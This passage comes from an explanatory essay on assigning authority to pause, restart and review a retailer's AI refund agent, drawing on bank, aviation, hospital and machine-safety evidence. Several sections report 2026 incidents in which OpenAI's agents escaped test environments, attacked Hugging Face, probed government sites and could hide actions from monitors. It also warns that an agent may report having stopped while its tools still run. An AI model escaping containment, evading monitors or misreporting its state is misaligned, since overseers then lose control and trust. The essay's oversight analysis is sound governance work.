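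The new guidance isn't enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank with a refund agent is supposed to use its general risk practices to choose suitable controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including agents. Banks may well keep their old restriction powers, since the new guidance contains no instruction to drop them.

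Singapore's framework does deal with agents. IMDA divides responsibilities among four groups:

- Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the procedure for escalating problems.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agent.
- Cyber security teams set baseline protections and respond to incidents.
- Users follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

None of the four lists includes the right to halt an agent. The framework does suggest temporarily halting the agent after a serious alert until a human reviewer can assess it, and it recommends that the software refuse an action by default when its approvers can't be reached. This default is useful overnight, but somebody still has to decide what happens next.

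IMDA's example from PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, shows how a company might assign the roles. PwC's agents draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight, a technology risk team advises on controls, and an engineering group monitors the system. This works without a named person to halt the agents because staff review every draft before using it, whereas the retailer's refunds go straight to the customer's bank.

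Singapore's MDDI stressed that humans are "ultimately accountable" (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Even with someone accountable after the event, the night team still needs to know whom to call.

The US standards institute NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its item MANAGE 2.4 asks organisations to have working ways to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results don't match its intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so. This trigger suits the retailer's case, since refunds for worn shoes don't match the intended use even though every system is working. However, the item doesn't name a role. Perez cites it, along with the AI Act's stop button, as a requirement without enough detail to determine who may stop the system.

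### Five ways to divide the authority

The retailer could adopt any of these options. The losses are again for the Wednesday fault, counted from the support worker's 3 a.m. report.

| Arrangement | Loss before refunds stop | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | $90,000 | He has the switch but can't tell a wrong refund from a promotion |
| Product owner alone | $240,000, or more if she refuses | She is asleep, and her own results make her wait for a 40% chance of a fault |
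| Owner decides, risk staff may veto a refusal | $240,000, or $1.14 million if she refuses | Nobody can use the veto until 9 a.m. |
| Executive only | $360,000 | She takes the engineer's advice 90 minutes later than he could have acted on it |
| Several may pause, few may refuse | $3,000 | A false alarm can leave refunds off for hours |

The last arrangement is layered, so that a small pause takes effect while people with more knowledge are still waking up. At the retailer it might work like this:

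- Any support worker may queue refunds for ten minutes.
- The support shift leader and the on-call engineer may each switch off refunds without asking the other.
- Either of them may pause the whole agent, unless a colleague who has read the chats disagrees.
- Risk staff may switch off refunds or tighten the limits, such as the largest refund the agent can grant alone.
- Only the product owner, or her deputy on the rota, may refuse a pause.
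- Executives decide about long pauses and settle disputes between the others the next day.

The $3,000 is the loss during the one minute the queue needs to take effect. After that, no refund goes out unless the shift leader clears it.

The layered scheme does worst when the alarm is false. If the refunds come from the boot maker's agreement, which nobody put on the list and the deputy doesn't know about, refunds stay off from 3 a.m. until the product owner wakes at 7. That costs $8,000 at $2,000 an hour, which the retailer would have kept if the decision were hers alone. But if the agent is faulty, leaving the decision to her costs $237,000 more than the layered scheme. The layered scheme is cheaper whenever the chance of a fault is above about 3%, and that chance is already 23% after a single attentive employee raises an alarm.

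Giving the right to two people is also worthwhile despite the unilateralist's curse, as long as the pause is small. With the same 60% and 2% rates, missed faults and needless pauses cost the retailer about $760 an hour when one person may switch off refunds. The cost falls to about $366 when two people may each do so alone, because they catch 84% of faults between them. If each could pause the whole agent alone, the cost would be $1,072, hardly better than the $1,116 for one named person, which is why a colleague has a say in pausing the whole agent.

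Only a few people can hold the right to refuse a pause, because each additional holder makes it easier to block a justified one. Even a single holder can do damage if her break-even point is 40%, so the product owner still has to write down her reason for refusing and decide again when the refusal expires. If she can't be reached, the pause goes ahead.

Risk staff are useful even though they work only during the day, because the product owner is most likely to refuse a pause when both are at work. A power to overrule her, like the one the 2011 bank guidance gave control staff over models, would cover those hours well. At night the deputy might refuse instead, and the retailer could limit that refusal to 15 minutes so that a tired deputy can't keep a faulty agent running until morning.

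Smaller companies may not have enough people to separate these roles. In a firm of six, the engineer who answers the alerts may also own the product and watch the sales, so his own worries determine when a pause seems worthwhile, and nobody else is there to disagree. He can still ask the payment provider to cap the agent's hourly refunds, and choose the cap when nothing is going wrong. A friend or adviser outside the firm who can see the refund records could also have a switch to pause the agent.

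## Why do people who may stop the work often not do it?

Under the layered scheme, the retailer's support workers, shift leader and engineer may each pause something without asking anyone, but the scheme saves money only if they do. People can fail to use even the simplest stop that Perez discusses, the red button beside an escalator. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat as the steps held him. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

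Perez treats such cases as rare, and passers-by have no training. Researchers have studied how often trained workers such as pilots, nurses and gas workers stop the work, and what keeps them from doing so. None of the research below concerns people who supervise AI agents, so anything it suggests about the retailer is by analogy.

### Pilots who land anyway

In a go-around, a crew breaks off a landing, climbs away and tries again. Most airlines require one when an approach is unstable, which means that below a set height the aircraft is still too fast, off its flight path, descending too quickly or not yet set up to land. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those and land in the rest.

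*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports an online survey of 2,340 pilots. The Presage Group, a research firm, ran it to find out why pilots often land from an unstable approach instead of making a go-around, which means abandoning the landing. Just over half of the pilots had done both within the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one event or the other, so that the comparison would not simply be between cautious pilots and bold ones.

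| What pilots reported | Went around | Landed anyway | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approach was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Able to anticipate a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% | No |
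| Should not have made the decision they did | 1.43 | 4.15 | Yes |

The pilots who landed were just as sure of their skill and their company's support as those who didn't. They differed in how risky they thought the approach was, and many later thought they had decided wrongly.

Random assignment could not make the flights alike. Pilots who described a go-around were more likely to report that they could not see enough to land (19% against 10%), so some of them had faced a harder approach. The answers also depend on memory, and pilots who landed safely may recall less danger than they felt at the time.

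Most of these landings went well, and pilots rated the statement "our landing was normal" 4.74 out of 6. Blajev and Curtis think this is how breaking the rule became ordinary practice, a process they call the normalization of deviance. This is their interpretation, because the survey questioned each pilot only once and could not track changes in belief.

The pilots also have reasons to disagree with the rule. When asked for their own limits, they said an aircraft should be on its flight path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet. The usual standard in poor visibility requires all of these to be right by 1,000 feet. Crews also report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that the current guidance may require go-arounds on approaches of very low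 risk, and they drafted looser criteria for airlines to try. So the share of wrong decisions is lower than 97%, although that 97% includes the most dangerous approaches.

Most airline managers seemed not to know how rarely crews followed the rule. In a second survey, of 128 managers, only 32% claimed to know how often crews across the industry followed it. Those who gave a figure estimated 20% on average, about seven times the true rate, and 34% for their own airline. Yet 91% of the managers surveyed worked for airlines that analysed flight data. Few of the managers who opened the survey completed it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject, so managers in general may know less. At the retailer, a manager who sees that nobody has pressed the button beside the chat for two months could likewise assume that the agent is sound.

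### Nurses who don't call

Hospital patients often show warning signs before their hearts stop, and ward staff often respond late. Some hospitals therefore let ward staff call a team of emergency or intensive-care specialists as soon as a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs cross set limits, or when staff are seriously worried. Calling the team is more like reporting a fault than pausing an agent, but a nurse faces the same choice of whether to act on her own judgement.

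*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new system, compared with 3.1 times in the others. But even with the new system, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and then went to intensive care.

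Patients fared about the same under both systems. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care came to 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the team and 5.86 without it. Chance could easily produce that gap. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET)*, think the most likely explanation is that the trial was too small. Such events were rarer and hospitals differed more than the investigators had expected, so a fair test would have needed more than 100 hospitals. The 30% may matter too, since a team can't help patients if nobody calls it.

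Other hospitals report similar gaps, though the figures measure different things. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, a study of nurses, found that staff at one hospital had fully followed the rules for calling help in only 12 of 144 serious events (8%). The study covered only cases that ended badly, which makes the staff look worse than they would across all patients. In *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016) found that staff at a Portuguese hospital had called late in 22.1% of 285 calls. That sample leaves out patients for whom nobody ever called, which makes the staff look better.

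### What an unused right is worth

The retailer's attentive employee spots 60% of faults and wrongly suspects one in 2% of sound hours. Suppose she acts on only 30% of her suspicions, the same share as the ward staff in the Australian trial. She then stops 18% of faults and pauses the agent wrongly in 0.6% of sound hours. The table shows how this reluctance affects the earlier rules for pausing the whole agent, if a false pause lasts an hour.

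| Who may pause | Cost per hour if staff always act | Cost per hour if they act 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| One named person | $1,116 | $1,595 |
| Any two of five must agree | $233 | $1,407 |
| Any one of five | $1,921 | $1,254 |

When people are reluctant to pause an agent, letting any one person do it goes from the most expensive rule to the cheapest, because a two-signature rule needs two reluctant people to act. If one named person had the right to pause and used it as rarely as pilots go around, 3% of the time, it would save the retailer about $20 an hour, compared with $684 if she always used it.

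The retailer therefore can't choose between these rules until it knows how often its staff act on what they see, which a list of who has permission doesn't show.

### Where a missed stop begins

Some people don't stop the work because they never see the fault. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, a review article, divides the failure to call a hospital's rapid response team into three stages: staff fail to detect a change in the patient, to record it or to act on it. In the hospital with the 144 serious events, staff had monitored the patient late in 81% of cases. Similarly, a support worker who hasn't opened the strange chats doesn't know that anything is wrong, so neither encouragement nor protection from blame will get her to pause the agent.

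Staff who have seen the warning signs seem to hold back most often because they doubt the case is serious enough. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a systematic review of how ward staff detect and report patients who are getting worse, summarises a 2012 study in four Australian hospitals. The researchers reviewed 570 patients' charts and interviewed 91 staff involved in missed calls to the rapid response team. About 69% had recognised that the patient met the criteria for a call, and 76% were quite or very concerned. The main reason for not calling, given by 52%, was that they felt the ward had the situation under control. These are the staff's own explanations, given after the event. The pilots' low ratings of risk also suggest that people hold back because they doubt the case is serious enough.

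A support worker at the retailer who can cancel wrong refunds by hand could easily cancel three and feel she has dealt with the problem, while the agent grants another 30 every minute.

Fear of blame is better documented in interviews than in numbers. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* combines interview studies and describes nurses who feared criticism for calling a team "incorrectly". An earlier review it discusses linked this fear to inexperience, poor criteria and dismissive replies from the team, which left nurses looking for reassurance that they had been right to call. Interviews can't establish how many calls the fear prevents. Among pilots, formal punishment can't explain much of the reluctance to go around instead of landing, since hardly any said their company reprimanded them for it. Fewer than half said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach,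 so many could carry on without expecting a reprimand.

In the same interviews, staff also described waiting for someone senior. Nurses kept to the traditional order of ringing the patient's own doctors first. For junior doctors, the biggest barrier was the custom of calling the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient. But higher rank doesn't reliably make people quicker. In a Brazilian hospital, also covered by the review of ward staff, 29.2% of doctors' calls to the team came late, compared with 17.6% of nurses' calls. The researchers measured the delay but didn't establish its cause. Perhaps doctors try more treatments themselves before they ask for help.

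The evidence on pressure to finish the job is mixed. Pilots rated company pressure as a very weak influence, about 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not they landed. Those who landed reported slightly more pressure than those who did not, both from colleagues (1.81 against 1.55) and from schedules and connecting passengers (1.60 against 1.43). People may underrate such pressure in themselves, and where almost everybody lands, pilots can feel expected to land without a manager telling them to.

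Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held 10 focus groups with people in various jobs in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, where many organisations give workers written authority to stop an unsafe task. They concluded that the decision to stop depends on procedures, equipment and relations with colleagues as well as the individual's willingness, and that written authority needs working conditions that support it. Focus groups can identify such influences but are poor at ranking them, so the study doesn't show which one a company should fix first.

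### Stopping as a way to finish the job

In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed repair crews at a water company. The crews often stopped work on a job, usually by handing it to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat it as finding the best way to get the job done, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

Written procedures made crews consider stopping but seldom led them to stop. If a crew couldn't follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably meet the same obstacle, so cancelling the job achieved nothing. Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that procedures, assertiveness training and stop-work policies are the best way to support crews. They suggest giving crews other ways to complete a job, which the crews can arrange themselves. The evidence comes from one company, but the researchers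 watched what people did instead of asking them about it later.

This is a reason for the retailer to relabel the button beside the chat. When a support worker presses a button marked "Stop the refund agent", she is halting the business on her own opinion. The button could instead be labeled "Send refunds to a person" and start the same queue. She would still be doing her job of handling refunds, and the customer would still get an answer.

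### What raised the rate where somebody tested it

The Australian trial is the best evidence that a company can increase the use of a right, because hospitals were randomly assigned to the new system, and calls nearly tripled in those that got it. The investigators taught staff through lectures, videos and booklets over four months, put the criteria on posters and every identity badge, and sent regular reminders until the six-month study period began. Since every hospital in that group got the whole package, the trial can't show how much of the increase came from the limits fixed in advance. After the reminders ended, each hospital had to keep its own staff aware, which may partly explain why the rate stayed at 30%.

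Training people to speak up has had mixed results. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* compares two workshops for anaesthetists, who then had to challenge colleagues in simulated operations. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that the anaesthetists spoke up more effectively, while Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant change. Pian-Smith's team had expected much higher scores because they had told participants that they would get chances to practise speaking up.

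Another review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, lists two studies in which junior doctors spoke up better after training and three in which more staff felt able to speak up afterwards. Those three studies are weaker evidence, because people who feel able to speak up may still not do it.

The aviation survey provides only weak evidence that letting any crew member call for a stop works as a remedy. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who landed. Part of that gap is to be expected, because somebody usually has to propose a go-around before one happens.

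Blajev and Curtis recommend calls that a pilot must make at set points on every approach, whether or not anything is wrong. If a pilot speaks only when she sees a problem, her silence could mean that there is no problem, that she missed one, or that she is afraid of the captain. The retailer could have each support worker confirm every two hours that the refunds she has read follow the policy, and the shift leader could check with anyone who hasn't answered.

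They think automatic alerts could be the most effective improvement, since an alert doesn't depend on a crew member being willing to offend the captain. They also want airlines to set targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Their report doesn't test any of these measures. A couple of airlines told them privately that their crews follow the rule almost every time, which suggests that the 3% rate is not inevitable, but nobody has checked those figures or isolated what those airlines do differently.

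A promise not to punish people addresses their fear of managers. The nurses' fear of criticism came partly from the team that answered their calls, and no discipline policy would change that. The shift leader's reply to a false alarm probably matters more: "These are from the boot maker's agreement, which nobody had put on the list. Thanks for catching that." The reply takes ten seconds, and the next support worker who hesitates may have heard about it. None of the studies described here measured the effect of such replies by themselves, though the workers at NUMMI used their cord in a plant where somebody came when they pulled it.

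### Rehearsing the stop

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes a stand-down drill in which staff order an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. Organisations would run the drill before giving an agent access to their systems. They would also run it with all their agents working together, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what several do jointly, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The proposal is aimed mainly at defence and critical infrastructure, and it includes no evidence that organisations that hold such drills stop agents faster.

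The drill as proposed tests the agent. Pilots and nurses had controls that worked and mostly didn't use them, so the retailer should begin the exercise one step earlier, with a person who has not yet noticed anything. It could run like this on a quiet night:

1. A manager plants a wrong refund, as in the test for a button that nobody has pressed lately, but this time the money goes to a card that belongs to the retailer.
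2. When the support worker presses the button, the shift leader responds as she would to a real alarm, and orders the refund tool off.
3. The engineer checks the stop from outside the agent. He looks at the payment provider's record for refunds issued after the order, tries one with the agent's own key, and confirms that the standby copy and any scheduled tasks have stopped too.
4. An hour later, someone checks again.

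The engineer should not rely on the agent's message that it has stopped, since a model can write that while its tools still work. The first test should include every agent involved in refunds, such as one that writes emails to customers. Otherwise, refunds may stop while customers still receive emails promising them. On a night when the agent earns $2,000 an hour, switching it off completely for 15 minutes costs $500, and testing refunds alone costs less.

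In *U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022), a doctor who was in on the experiment also broke minor hygiene rules on purpose, in front of anaesthesia teams working on a dummy patient. All the teams received information about hygiene, but one group also practised speaking up, so that any difference between the groups would come from the practice. The retailer could split its support staff in the same way before paying to train all of them.

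A single drill shows whether the switch works but gives little evidence of staff habits. If the retailer plants 20 conversations over a year, staff who act on 60% of faults will press the button 10 times or more in about 87% of years, while staff who act on 30% will do so in about 5%. A score below 10 is a reasonable sign that staff are less ready to act than the retailer assumed. The manager should keep individual scores out of performance reviews. Otherwise staff will learn to look for the test and press the button at anything odd, which would raise both the score and the number of false pauses.

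## Who may restart a paused agent, and who reviews the decision?

A support worker can pause refunds after reading three odd chats, but whoever restarts them has to know why the agent broke the policy, whether the repair works and what has piled up in the queue. Finding this out takes longer. On Friday evening, each minute before the pause cost the retailer $3,000. With refunds off and the agent still selling shoes, each minute of waiting costs about $33, so the retailer has time to consult several people.

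Restarting also requires more certainty than pausing. Switching off refunds was worthwhile once the chance of a fault passed 1.1%, so they should stay off until the chance that the fault remains falls below 1.1%. If the engineers are 95% sure of their repair, turning refunds fully back on would save about $1,900 an hour on average, but the 5% chance that the repair failed would cost an average of $9,000 an hour.

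### One action to stop, several to start

Industrial machines already have different rules for stopping and starting. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing except protective functions such as fire suppression. Designers must ensure that the person at the button doesn't have to weigh the consequences before pressing it.

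No start command may then work until somebody deliberately resets the machine. The reset itself must not start the machine, only allow it to be started again. ISO also requires the instructions to include an inspection before the reset. A machine-safety standard allows a reset only if every safeguard is working, according to a clause headed *5.2.2 Manual reset function* that a poster copied to a forum for control engineers.

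Software often allows restarts that break these rules. The pause button may become a resume button, so a second click restarts the agent. Hosting software may restart any program that stops, as if it had crashed. At the retailer, turning off the pause should only permit a restart, and someone should have to order the restart separately. Until someone does, neither the hosting software nor the standby copy should be able to start issuing refunds.

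ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as an addition to ordinary safeguards, not a replacement for them. So if an agent has a known fault, the retailer should not restart it on the grounds that the support worker caught the fault last time and will probably catch it again.

The standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Similarly, pausing an airline's rebooking agent on a stormy night would do little to reduce the risk unless human agents are ready to take over.

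### Who confirms the repair

A single person may pause refunds, but someone other than the product owner should confirm the repair. If she is held responsible for all the lost sales but only a sixth of the harm, restarting improves her own results once the chance of a remaining fault falls below about 6%. At 5% she would turn refunds back on, and the retailer would lose an extra $7,100 an hour on average. The engineer who wrote the repair shouldn't confirm it either, because he is likely to test for the mistakes he has already thought of.

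Risk staff have no such stake, but they don't work weekends. Waiting for them from 9 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would cost $120,000 in refund handling alone. The retailer could train the support shift leaders to confirm repairs outside office hours, because they know the policy and can read test refunds. Risk staff may also take too long to approve a restart, since they lose little by waiting. The product owner should be able to propose a restart at any time and appeal a refusal to an executive.

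Restarting after a false pause should take fewer steps. If the shift leader finds that a promotion explains the refunds, she can write down which one and release the queue herself. Requiring a full inspection before every restart would turn ten-minute false pauses into long ones, and the length of false pauses largely determines whether the retailer can let people pause the agent on their own authority.

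### The return of the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March.

On 18 November 2020, the FAA lifted its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, twenty months after issuing it. Before each aircraft could return to service, its airline had to install new flight-control software, change some of the wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. Pilots needed new training. The FAA had published draft conditions for public comment that August. It also kept the authority to certify the aircraft Boeing had built during the grounding, so Boeing could not approve them itself.

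The retailer can clear each copy of its agent separately, as was done with each aircraft, though it doesn't need twenty months to repair a refund tool. If the engineer repairs the main agent and forgets the standby copy, the old fault returns the next time the standby takes over.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice after its agents got out of their test environments, and the company itself decided when to resume. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It had also paused many training and test jobs involving Astra, its next model, and restarted safety research first as it moved jobs to more secure systems.

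OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The post included results from simulations built from the hardest tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra, but the restarted run was for future versions of it. OpenAI ran the tests itself and published the results four days after the restart.

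Neither post names the person who approved a restart. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, which suggests that the government had not ordered the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the August announcement that the company was rewriting its main security document, so the rules it would apply were still changing.

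OpenAI paused again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the decision to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) linked it to the research model that had bypassed its internet restrictions. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that further safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses.

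OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's evidence. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some escaped to the live internet. It then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

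The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that had analysed the Hugging Face attack, reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

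| | 737 MAX | OpenAI's August restart | OpenAI's October restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | 20 months | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days |
| Who allowed the return | The FAA | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Conditions announced beforehand | A detailed draft, open to comment | More evidence of good behaviour, with no pass mark | Confidence in new safeguards |
| Main evidence published | With the decision | 4 days after the restart | 22 days after the restart |

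OpenAI had reasons to move faster than the FAA, since each week of delay held up its research and it was still running tests under tighter controls. Publishing the evidence late also avoids revealing weaknesses before they are patched. But outsiders could not have objected to either restart before it happened.

OpenAI's pauses are also a limited precedent for pausing a live agent, because the company kept working on customer-facing products during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By contrast, a retailer that switches off its refund agent hears from customers within the hour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that by 24 November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases, and that OpenAI had just released a new version of Astra.

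### Restarting the refund agent

Perez found that none of the legal rules on AI he surveyed fully sets out when a halted system may resume. He regards the staged return of Claude Fable 5 as an example of what they leave out. The retailer therefore needs its own restart procedure, and it should write the conditions before anyone has made a repair they might want to defend.

1. **Find the cause.** The engineer runs the three chats through a test copy with the old instructions, where the wrong refunds should reappear, and then through the repaired copy, where they shouldn't. If the old copy also refuses them, he hasn't found the cause.
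2. **Test the safeguards.** Someone presses the support worker's button and checks that refunds go into the queue.
3. **Clear the queue.** Staff release or cancel every waiting refund. Otherwise, switching the tool on could pay them all at once.
4. **Start with part of the traffic.** The agent handles 5% of refund requests, and a person reads each refund before the money leaves.
5. **Sign.** The shift leader or a member of the risk staff records their name, the time and what they checked, and says what would make them switch refunds off again.

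OpenAI's experience shows why the first step matters. In July, the company rebuilt a service that agents had taken over, and it resumed the tests on 7 July without understanding why the agents were using the service. The next day, the agents found another way out. If the retailer can't find the cause, it could restart the refund agent with a narrower job, using ordinary software to send every order more than 30 days old to a person, whatever the agent decides.

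Friday's fault produced about 30 wrong refunds a minute. If it were still there, and customers kept asking at the same rate, a trial with 5% of requests would produce about 15 wrong refunds in ten minutes. When the agent works correctly, it grants 20,000 refunds in four weeks, so the same trial would normally produce about one refund every 40 minutes. The shift leader may see no refunds during the ten minutes, so she should send a few test requests to make sure the agent is receiving requests.

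The trial won't catch a fault that causes only a few errors a day. An agent that wrongly refunds five pairs of shoes a day would make one such mistake every four days, on average, in a 5% trial, so somebody has to keep reading a sample of refunds after the restart.

### A pause that ends in a decision

A timer that turns refunds back on could restart a faulty agent at 1 a.m. because the engineer had fallen asleep. Without a timer, refunds could stay off for weeks while everyone assumed someone else was dealing with it. At $2,000 an hour, a four-week pause would cost $1.34 million.

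When the time limit runs out, refunds should stay off and the next person in the chain should get a call. That person then has to restart the agent through the procedure, extend the pause with a written reason, or permanently narrow the agent's job. The retailer might set the limit at one hour for a pause of the whole agent, which costs $20,000 an hour, and at four hours for a pause of refunds alone.

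In November 2026, Anthropic attached a condition like this to a delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by then. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The retailer's product owner would face similar pressure if she chose the time limit during a pause, so the retailer should set it in advance.

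### Reviewing the decision

The record of a pause should show who ordered it, when, which chats they had read, who objected and why, and who restarted the agent and on what evidence. Software can fill in much of this if the support worker's pause button attaches the chat she was reading. The engineer should save the faulty agent's instructions before changing them, or the repair will destroy the evidence. The reviewers also need the payment provider's records, because the agent can't alter them.

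Reviewers should ask the same questions of someone who paused a sound agent and someone who refused to pause a faulty one. Suppose the support worker queued refunds for ten minutes one night because she didn't know about the boot maker's agreement, and on Friday the product owner kept refunds on for 15 minutes because she thought there was a promotion.

| Question | Support worker's false pause | Product owner's refusal |
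|---|---|---|
| What had she seen? | Three chats that broke the written policy | Three chats that broke the written policy |
| What was she wrong about? | The boot maker's agreement allowed the refunds | There was no promotion |
| Could she have checked in time? | No, nobody had listed the agreement | Yes, in a few minutes |
| What did it cost? | About $50 | $45,000 |
| What should change? | The agreement goes on the list | A refusal has to name the promotion |

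The reviewers should look at a few refusals each month that did no harm, along with reports that nobody answered, because companies will be tempted to review only decisions that turned out badly. If the product owner refuses to pause the agent without opening the chats, she has made a poor decision even if the agent happens to be sound, and next time it may cost $45,000.

Nobody should be penalized for a false pause that was reasonable at the time. When an attentive employee is right to pause on her own alarm, the agent still turns out to be sound about three times in four, so punishing false pauses would punish good decisions. It could also strongly discourage staff from pausing. If a worker would pay $100 to avoid a reprimand for a false pause and values thanks for a correct one at $10, pausing is worthwhile for her only when she is at least 91% sure that the agent is faulty.

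That employee would raise about 13 false alarms and 4 real ones in four weeks of round-the-clock work. A long meeting about each would be a punishment, so a short false pause should get one line in a list. The retailer can save full reviews for long pauses, refusals to pause that left a fault running, and repeated pauses over the same complaint. Risk staff should lead these reviews with a support worker and an engineer. The product owner should give her account but not decide whether somebody else's pause was reasonable.

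### When someone misuses the pause

If people face no consequences for pausing an agent needlessly, some will do it to get a quiet half hour or to win an argument with the product owner. Perez raises the same problem with escalators, where a sudden stop without good cause can injure riders.

British railway law dealt with a similar risk by punishing only unreasonable use of alarms. The Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required trains that ran more than twenty miles without stopping to give passengers a way to alert the crew, and it set a penalty of up to £5 for using it "without reasonable and sufficient cause". A passenger who smelled burning and raised the alarm had reasonable cause, even if the smoke came from a bonfire beside the track.

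At the retailer, a worker who queues refunds after reading a chat that seems to break the policy has reasonable cause, even if she is wrong. A worker who presses the button repeatedly with no chat open probably doesn't. The reviewers should ask for her explanation before they call it misuse, and could then take away her access to the button before considering any other discipline.

The retailer can be patient about small pauses. A worker who queued refunds needlessly once an hour through an eight-hour shift would cost it about $400, as much as Friday's fault cost in eight seconds. The pattern would be visible in the record the next day.
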